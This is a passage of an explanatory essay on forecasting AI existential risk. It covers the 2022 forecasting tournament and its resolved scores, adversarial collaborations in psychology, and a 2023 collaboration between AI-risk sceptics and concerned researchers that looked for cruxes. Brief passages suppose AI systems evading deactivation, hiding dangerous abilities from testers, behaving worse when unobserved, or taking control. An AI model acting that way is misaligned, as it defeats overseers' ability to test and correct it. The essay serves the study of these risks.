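In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters then gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 6%. Hadshar compares these figures with the same people's earlier forecasts for extinction by AI, 0.225% and 2%, and concludes that the superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled. That conclusion is doubtful, because the survey question asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to be the cause. During the tournament, the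 two groups had already given 1% and 6% for extinction from any cause, so the assumption may not have made either group more worried.

All of these small numbers may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. They put similar questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate for extinction by AI was 2%, between the experts' median and the superforecasters'. When the organisers then showed the same people a list of rare events with their known probabilities, the median fell to one in 30 million. In a later version without the rarest events, several people picked the lowest number on the list. Many of the public had apparently used 2% to mean "very unlikely". When Karger gave his interview, his team had not yet tried this on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to thinking in probabilities but may also be affected.

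### How little anyone moved

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% in the last, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the groups roughly halved, from 5.5 to about 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

Karger told 80,000 Hours that persuasion was "largely a wash". The change in forecasts about AI is statistically significant by the usual test only if each person's forecast is independent of the others, which is unlikely among people who had been talking for months. News about AI during those months may also have changed people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) that few minds changed, even among the most active participants.

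About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts who left couldn't revise their forecasts, so the figures may understate how much a full discussion would have changed them. Karger thought the dropout rate was a big problem for measuring persuasion, though he suspected the people who left wouldn't have changed their minds much anyway.

Several participants said there was too little real argument to persuade anyone. One estimated that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and that its quality was barely above that of ordinary internet comments. Another recalled having a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and usually waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the question. A third pointed out that superforecasters and experts met only after months of work, when they were tired and no longer had to post. There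 were also many questions, and one participant spent 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics.

Other participants complained that few of the experts knew machine learning well. One sceptic found that most of the people worried about AI understood it only superficially and had not engaged with critics such as Quintin Pope, who later won one of Open Philanthropy's largest essay prizes. The experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, but each participant met only some of the others, so a team could easily have had none of these researchers.

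Karger followed the discussions as they happened and partly agreed. He said some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He added that critics can always say participants should have thought harder, and that earlier studies of experts on these risks had less engagement than his.

Karger described one unproductive exchange. An expert based a forecast on *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates existential risks. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. The superforecaster was reasonably asking for an argument instead of testimony. In other cases, Karger saw people change a forecast after a teammate reminded them of a fact.

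Some experts weren't allowed to make all their arguments. The tournament's funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens would spread dangerous information, so the organisers left out the question about them until a survey at the end. A biology expert who thought the superforecasters underestimated biological threats partly blamed the rule against sharing dangerous information for the failure to convince them. The superforecasters had to take the expert's word for the danger or ignore it, much as the public must when an AI company doesn't publish its tests.

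Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest as an explanation that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding is weak support, since anyone who sincerely thinks the danger is decades away would forecast the same way. The second is stronger support, because these participants were wrong about something the organisers could check.

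The participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear threats. They may think that AI will make the other dangers worse. They may also have a general sense that the world is fragile, in which case much of their worry would remain even after a good argument about AI alignment.

Karger concluded that strongly held beliefs were harder to shift than he had expected, and that the tournament had no one to guide the two sides towards the points on which they disagreed. In 2023 the institute ran a smaller study, only on AI, that tried to provide this guidance.

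### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which seems to count each target date as a separate question, published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best secondary school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The table also shows the probabilities both groups gave to the scores AI systems reached on three standard tests.

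| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold-medal level by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts forecast these four results badly, and the superforecasters did worse. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally as guides to AI progress should have moved to about 79% in favour of the experts after it. The ratios for the other three results are between 2 and 3.5. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, but that would count one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, four times.

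The experts had less of an advantage in forecasting spending on AI. Epoch AI estimated that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%, and the experts 6% to 20%. The experts' range includes forecasts from people in other fields because too few AI specialists answered for their forecasts to be reported separately.

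Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but the faster progress happened only in AI.

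Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. But the typical participant did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. These formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the trend formula.

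### Whom to trust about 2100

Short-range accuracy has so far not shown whose long-range forecasts to believe, although the organisers had hoped it would. The institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

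Karger had expected this before the scores came in. He had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their short-range forecasts were similar, so the results could hardly favour either camp. The short-range questions were mostly about how quickly technology would improve, while the camps disagreed about what very capable systems would do decades later and whether people could control them.

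The Olympiad result is therefore a good reason to trust the superforecasters less on when advanced AI will arrive, but a weaker reason to trust them less on whether it would kill people once it arrived. A reader might want to correct only their timelines and keep their judgement of the danger. However, the tournament has no estimate that isolates extinction caused by AI if AGI arrives, because the survey question that assumed AGI by 2070 was about extinction without a specified cause.

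Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's forecasts, are another possible guide. Participants with the best scores were less worried about every kind of risk. For extinction by AI by 2100, the top fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088% and the top fifth of experts 0.24%. If skill at predicting opinions goes with skill at predicting events, the true risk is probably lower than either group's median. But the top fifth of experts was only five people. The superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that they are a small community who often discuss forecasts together. Someone with a low forecast could also do well at predicting superforecasters just by assuming they shared it.

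Some of the questions due to be resolved in 2030 should separate the groups more clearly. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, that would favour the experts' view on timing by nine to one, but it wouldn't settle the question of extinction.

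Karger warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups, since both could be wrong in the same direction. He suggested that people facing a decision work through it with each group's figures. Clancy did this when he asked whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm, given that it might help someone cause a catastrophe. His results depended heavily on which group's figures he used.

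The disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts matters much less for some other decisions. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different existential risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI only when they were asked, at the end of the tournament, to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. The superforecasters' answers are more informative than the experts', because an AI specialist who recommends spending money on AI risk may expect to receive some of it.

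## Joint studies by scientific opponents in psychology

Karger thought the 2022 tournament had lacked someone to direct the two sides to the points they disagreed on. An adversarial collaboration usually has such a person, a neutral arbiter who helps the opponents design a study and publish it together. The Forecasting Research Institute borrowed the method for its 2023 project on AI risk, but psychologists had already used it for years on questions they could test directly.

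### Kahneman's protocol

Scientists who doubt a colleague's paper usually publish a critique, and the colleague publishes a reply. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, drew up a protocol for working with a critic instead. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tried it out and published an amended version. They called the method new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had done something similar earlier, with Edwin Locke. These are the main rules:

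1. The opponents consider asking a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter, who collects the data and settles disagreements.
2. They agree on a first study. Each tries to name results that would change their mind at least a little, and says how they would interpret results they don't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
3. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment.
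4. They write one article together. If they still disagree, each adds a separate discussion, and they fix the length of these in advance.
5. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one of the opponents if the other stops cooperating.

The rules do not require anyone to be unbiased. The written predictions make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, and the arbiter's control of the data makes it harder to hide one. A biased opponent can even be useful. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, quotes an argument by Ceci and colleagues (2024) that each side will want to test the other's predictions severely, which should give readers more confidence in the conclusion.

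The 2001 study examined a well-known puzzle in which participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student. Most people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had argued that people make this mistake because they judge how closely Linda resembles a stereotype.

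Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" partly caused the mistake. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites people from both groups, so some participants might have taken "bank tellers and feminists" to include all the feminists. Hertwig expected the mistake to disappear if the question asked how many of 100 women like Linda are "bank tellers and are feminists", while Kahneman expected it to remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. A different group of participants estimated each category, and in two of the experiments the groups also estimated unrelated filler categories such as high school teachers.

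| Average estimate out of 100 | One filler | No fillers | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

With fillers, people made the mistake under both wordings, as Kahneman had predicted. Without fillers, Hertwig's wording eliminated the mistake, which Kahneman said completely surprised him. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes avoid it. They still disagreed about why the fillers mattered.

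Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 1,032 people, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. Their results for Linda supported Kahneman and Tversky's explanation.

### Income and happiness

Kahneman was later on one side of a dispute about whether money makes people happier. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that asked Americans yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had felt happy or worried for much of the previous day. Average happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off.

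Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that average happiness kept rising with income well beyond $200,000, and that each doubling of income went with roughly the same gain. He had prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones, usually several times a day, to say how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good".

The two men worked together on an explanation, with Mellers as facilitator, and published it in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They began by agreeing that both findings were valid and that Killingsworth's scale was the more sensitive measure, so if the plateau was real, it should appear somewhere in his data. They guessed that it applied only to an unhappy minority, whose misery money relieves up to a point, and that happier people keep getting happier as their income rises.

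To test this, they compared people at the same rank of happiness within each income bracket and measured how steeply happiness rose with income below and above $100,000, roughly the old threshold adjusted for inflation.

Among people at the 15th percentile, meaning that 15% of their income bracket were less happy, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, a value not distinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile it fell only from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people the slope became steeper above $100,000, which neither side had expected. The flattening among the least happy and the steepening among the happiest roughly cancelled out, so average happiness rose steadily with income, as Killingsworth had reported.

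Kahneman and Deaton had missed the continued gains because their questions were too easy to answer positively. High earners gave an average of 89% of the possible positive answers. Someone whose happiness rose from 70 to 90 out of 100 might have said yes both times, so the survey could detect differences only among unhappy people. Killingsworth had missed the plateau because he looked only at averages.

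Both were therefore partly right, but the effect is small. The median person with a household income of $250,000 was only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the median person with $15,000.

Arslan (2024) criticised the reconciliation in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointing out that Killingsworth and Kahneman had taken the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it from the new data. Their method also allowed happiness to jump at the threshold. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a straight line fitted the unhappy group about as well as a bent one. Any levelling off seemed to start only above $200,000, where there were few people to study.

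Two opponents can thus agree on something that is still in doubt. Each had a reason to like a conclusion under which both original papers were partly correct. Killingsworth also analysed his own data, which the 2001 protocol would have put under the arbiter's control. Deaton took no part. But Killingsworth had published figures for each participant, so Arslan could check the joint conclusion without trusting either side.

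### Political ideology and rigid beliefs

Researchers who agree on the data do not always agree on what they mean. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from three camps. One camp predicted that conservatives would change their beliefs less than liberals when shown new evidence. Another predicted no relationship between conservatism and rigidity. The third predicted that people at both political extremes would be the most rigid, which is compatible with either of the other predictions.

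The opponents started with 44 ways of measuring rigidity and discarded every one that any of them thought flawed. The only one left was how far people move towards a claim after seeing evidence for it. They then tested political statements on 2,012 people to find pairs that favoured neither side. In one pair, the first statement was that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors.

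Both studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans beforehand. In total, 6,181 people rated such statements for accuracy from 0 to 100, read supporting evidence and rated them again. The moderator who did the analysis had not published first-authored work supporting any of the camps. In one study, liberals moved 20.4 points towards the evidence and conservatives moved 17.7; in the other, the shifts were 14.7 and 12.8.

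With the studies combined, people who described themselves as one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) more conservative moved about one point less. People who were one standard deviation more extreme moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less. When Bowes and colleagues measured conservatism by attitudes to particular issues such as abortion, it had no clear relationship with rigidity.

The opponents agreed on these numbers, but they had deliberately not decided beforehand how large a difference would count. Those who expected conservatives to be more rigid would have won on people's descriptions of their own politics if any statistically significant effect had counted, but those who expected no relationship would have won if the threshold had been two points per standard deviation. Bowes and colleagues accept that supporters of either view may see the results as reasonably strong support for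 it.

They had left the question open because any cut-off would be arbitrary. It would be, but setting one in advance at least stops each side from later picking the one that suits it. Opponents who study whether AI models deceive their testers would have the same problem if they agreed on the experiment but not on how much deception would be alarming.

### Whether the opponents change their minds

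Kahneman said in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, "People don't change their minds." The best data come from a survey by Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied, three of whom had been arbiters.

Of 29 respondents, ten (34%) reported that someone had updated their beliefs, seven (24%) reported no updating and twelve (41%) said it was complicated. The question was whether "either of you" had shifted, so a yes could mean that only the opponent had. Respondents tended to say that the results supported their own side, and none said the results had favoured the opponent. Five complained that their opponent had not changed their view enough. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the evidence had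 not called for it, because both sides had usually been exaggerating.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, and nobody replied from an abandoned one. If none of the 58 people who didn't reply had seen any updating, the share who had would fall from 34% to 11%. Isch and colleagues also relied on people's memories and had no record of participants' beliefs before and after the projects. Clark and Tetlock lead a project at the University of Pennsylvania that promotes adversarial collaboration, so they have a stake in its reputation, although they reported these limits themselves.

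Twenty-seven respondents said they would take part in another joint study, though nine of them only under particular conditions. Most thought the work was better than their usual research, and serious conflict was rare. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) is much more critical, arguing that such projects are rare, often end with a call for more research, and do not overcome human bias. It proposes having AI declare a winner.

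### Help from language models

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a more limited role in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026). The dispute began in 2022, when Rasha Kardosh and colleagues reported that people overestimate the number of faces from the smaller group in a display, and do so more when that group is also a minority in their society. White Americans, for example, overestimated a small number of Black faces more than a small number of white ones.

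In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) thought the extra overestimation came from brightness, because dark faces stand out against the white background of the original display. When they repeated the experiment with white and black backgrounds, the result depended on the background. They found a similar pattern with light and dark grey circles, where ethnicity could not be a factor.

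For the joint project, large language models extracted each side's claims, organised them and suggested experiments. The researchers then refined the designs and ran two preregistered experiments, varying the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities. People overestimated a minority more when it was also a minority where they lived, as Kardosh's side had claimed. If brightness were the whole cause, the same faces should have produced the same error in every community. After both camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

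This is one of the better outcomes in the literature, but it is hard to know how much the AI contributed. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues did not compare the project with one run without AI help, and a well-chosen experiment might have had the same effect on its own. They suggest that an AI tool can also make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. Impartiality would be harder to arrange in a dispute about AI risk, because a company with a stake in the answer would probably have made the tool.

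### What a forecast about 2100 lacks

The happiness and minority studies had three advantages that forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 can only partly share: both sides accepted the same data, they could run a decisive analysis or experiment straight away, and their theories predicted different results for an outcome they could measure.

Opponents can share published experiments and incident reports, but AI companies keep many of their results private. An arbiter with access to those results might help, if both sides trusted its summary. Human extinction is a measurable outcome, but a permanent loss of control is much harder to measure. Even Carlsmith and Garfinkel found cases they could not clearly classify as disempowerment.

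The most serious problem is that no test is available now. Nobody can yet observe 2100, so opponents have to use earlier events as substitutes, and a substitute is useful only if they predict different outcomes for it. The short-range questions in the 2022 tournament were poor substitutes because the people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers.

Some narrower disputes do meet all three conditions. Using the same models and an agreed threshold, opponents could test whether current models behave worse when they believe nobody is watching. The result would bear on how hard alignment is, but opponents could still disagree about whether it applies to much more capable systems, or whether people would regain control after a failure.

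The rule about recording in advance what would change one's mind works for distant forecasts too. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and says that a planned experiment would raise this to 30% if models misbehaved and lower it to 15% if they did not. For those figures to be consistent, the person must think misbehaviour has a one-in-three chance, since

1/3 × 30% + 2/3 × 15% = 20%.

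An arbiter can check that before the experiment begins. If the models then misbehave and the person still says 20%, the arbiter can ask the person to justify departing from the recorded answer.

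## Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk to spend eight weeks finding out why. Few people had changed their minds in the 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues ran, and critics blamed thin discussion. The new project had fewer participants, more time, moderators and a single subject. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024). A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

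Eleven participants, whom the organisers called sceptics, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected each of them to give a figure above 10%. Everyone earned an hourly fee for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

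They all forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of AI systems would not count.

Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. The organisers moderated about 35 calls, and stepped in a few times when exchanges turned combative. Participants and organisers together came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Everyone spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four questions, most of them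 reworded from those 33. In their report, Rosenberg and colleagues give the sceptics aliases beginning with A to K and the concerned participants aliases beginning with P to Z.

### Who changed their forecast

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
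| People who raised their forecast | 5 | 0 |
| People who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

The sceptics did not adopt the other side's view. Their mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose slightly. One further sceptic's forecast rose only because the first version contained a typing error.

The concerned group's forecasts fell by a total of 55 percentage points, but three of the six participants who moved credited events outside the project. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a public statement by leading figures in the field, apparently the extinction statement that Sam Altman signed. Together, these three participants account for 38 of the 55 points.

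Of the other three, one had found evidence that other human species fared less badly after *Homo sapiens* arrived than the forecaster had expected, and one gave no reason. Only the last clearly credited the project, going from 65% to 55% after forum discussions and the quick forecasts. This person now put more weight on AI taking over without killing everyone, which the definition left out, and had not become much more optimistic about AI.

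Some sceptics changed their forecasts because of an argument and others because of testimony. One raised their forecast after a discussion of instrumental convergence and learning that someone else was more worried than expected, but later lowered it. Another doubled their forecast because most people had given higher ones. A third said on a call that there was perhaps an even chance they would change their forecast within seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. Someone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, so this person multiplied theirs by ten.

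Fifteen of the 22 changed their forecast for reasons other than the typing error. That is a larger share than the third of psychologists who told Isch and colleagues that someone had updated, but the 15 include people who made even the smallest revision. The project also had no control group of similar people who followed the same news without taking part, so nobody can say how much the discussions contributed.

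### The funder's part in the design

Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended or approved concerned participants. In preparation, the organisers asked the sceptics to read *The Most Important Century*, a series by Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had suggested. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts, one of whom came from Open Philanthropy. The organisers did not assign comparable reading to the concerned group.

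If this lopsided preparation had any effect, it should have made the sceptics more worried. They read the case for concern, questioned people who believed it and spent 80 hours on the subject, yet their forecasts hardly changed. Lack of exposure to the arguments is therefore a poor explanation for their low forecasts. The design supports a weaker conclusion about the concerned group, because nobody tested whether its members would have changed their forecasts after 80 hours with the best sceptical writing, such as the more critical reviews of Carlsmith's report.

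Open Philanthropy's researchers would also judge some of the questions. AI would count as the cause of a catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel of these researchers thought the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. Half the panel would be staff working on global health and half staff working on long-run risks. The panel could not be expected to meet after an extinction, but the rule defined what forecasters were predicting.

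The organisers published the result even though it would have disappointed a funder that wanted its own views confirmed. They also released the code and everyone's conditional forecasts, identified by alias, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, so outsiders can redo the analysis.

### Whether the sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

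1. The two sides had not engaged enough, or did not understand each other's arguments.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen in the longer term.
4. They disagreed about matters more basic than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

To test the first, the organisers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The answers mostly matched. Sceptics correctly reported that the other group thought alignment was technically hard, progress was faster than predicted and developers had reasons to be careless. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very difficult and the case for high risk was mostly theoretical.

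However, each group's account of the other was missing points central to the dispute. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that human survival requires many things to go right. The concerned group's account of the sceptics, as the organisers condensed it, lacked two of the sceptics' main points: that there is little evidence that AI systems will want to harm people, and that 2100 is too soon.

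Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right because, as they acknowledge, a person can summarise an argument without understanding it deeply, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

### What a crux is worth to one person

To look for differences about the near future, the organisers compared cruxes by their value of information. This is how much someone expects the answer to a question to change their forecast, weighting each possible answer by how likely they think it is. By this measure, a shocking event that will almost certainly not happen is a poor crux, and so is a likely event that would change nobody's mind.

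They measured changes in forecasts with logarithms, because going from 0.1% to 0.2% is often a more important change than going from 15% to 18%. If an answer moves someone from probability p to probability q, the size of the change is

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

with logarithms to base 10. Suppose a rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. D is then the improvement in score that someone who now believes q expects from having switched away from p. If C is the crux and U is the catastrophe, the value of information is

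P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U)).

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and says her forecast would rise to 28% if that happened. For her figures to be consistent, her forecast must fall to 15.7% if AI doesn't develop these abilities by then.

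The change from 20% to 28% has a size of 0.00797, and the change from 20% to 15.7% has a size of 0.00267. The value of information is therefore

0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045.

The most informative thing Alice could learn is whether the catastrophe will happen. That would be worth

0.2 × log(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log(1/0.8) = 0.217,

so her crux provides about 2% of the maximum. This is similar to the score of the concerned group's best questions about 2030.

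The maximum is much lower for sceptics, because someone who is nearly certain has little left to learn. It is 0.0034 for a person at 0.1%, about a seventieth of the maximum for a person at 25%. It would also be inconsistent for the person at 0.1% to expect to become worried. They can give at most a 10% chance to an event that would raise their forecast to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already the full 0.1%.

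The table shows the median answers for seven of the questions. Before any crux was settled, the median was 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event, concerned | Chance of event, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
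| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |
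| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Different evidence would change the two groups' minds. A theoretical solution to alignment would almost end the median concerned participant's worry but would not change the median sceptic's view. Sceptics cared more about whether anyone could build a weapon capable of killing everyone, and whether an AI system had been caught seeking power.

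Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release. People often argue about both as if they mattered to the risk of extinction.

The exact rankings are uncertain because each group had only eleven people. The organisers drew many random samples from the participants to see how often the order changed. The sceptics' top question ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but the order of many lower-ranked questions was mostly due to chance.

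### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The value of information concerns one person's forecast, while a second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much two people expect their disagreement to shrink once they learn the answer to a question. The question about METR did best on this second measure. Counting both its versions, it produced the largest expected reduction in disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

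The organisers illustrate it with the pair in the middle of the ranking, Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe at the start | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a METR finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

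A positive finding would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. To average the two possible gaps, the organisers combined Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% into a compromise probability of 22.2%, the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 percentage points.

This is one point less than before, or about 4.5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues give 5.35% because they measure disagreement with logarithms. They also put the expected gap at 21.48 points, apparently by applying this 5.35% to the gap in ordinary percentage points.

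The improvement is small because neither person expects their own forecast to change on average. Weighted by Yael's own probabilities, the two possible forecasts, 30.5% and 19.4%, average to Yael's current forecast of 22.9%. The expected gap shrinks only because the compromise probability is 9.3 points below Yael's 31.5%. Multiplying 9.3% by the 11.1 points between Yael's two possible forecasts gives the one point of convergence.

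A crux can therefore close a large gap only if the two people disagree strongly about whether the event will happen and agree about what it would mean. Flint, a sceptic, gave the METR finding a 1% chance, and Riley, in the concerned group, gave it 55%. By the organisers' measure, resolving the question would remove about 23% of their disagreement.

Participants disagreed about whether explosive economic growth would happen and what it would mean for AI risk. They forecast the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four thought it would make no difference. Stella, in the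 concerned group, reasoned that such growth would mean people had found a way to control very powerful AI. If the growth happened, many pairs of participants would disagree more about the risk of catastrophe.

Participants also disagreed about what a METR finding would mean. Gus and Kim, both sceptics, would have raised their forecasts to 5%, from 0.5% and 0.02% respectively. Five concerned participants would have raised theirs by between 5 and 20 points, but Ume would have lowered his or her forecast from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a misaligned system clever enough to have these abilities would probably hide them, so one that displayed them to testers was probably aligned. This explains why the concerned group's median after a positive finding is no higher than its initial median.

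If the concerned group's probabilities for the METR finding are right, the median sceptic would learn about 120 times as much from the answer as the sceptics' own probabilities imply. Someone confident in the concerned group's view could offer the sceptics a bet on the finding.

### Waiting for other people to change their minds

Each group's most informative question about 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk at 5% or more. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their estimates had halved. A fall from 4%, roughly Shah's estimate for Carlsmith's argument, to 2% would count the same as a fall from Soares's 77% to 38%.

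The superforecasters' opinions were worth 1.15% of the maximum to the median sceptic and 0.43% to the median concerned participant. The alignment researchers' opinions were worth 2.43% to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median sceptic. Gus said that if researchers who had failed to convince him so far later changed their views, that might not be a reason for him to change his, and that it would depend on why they had changed.

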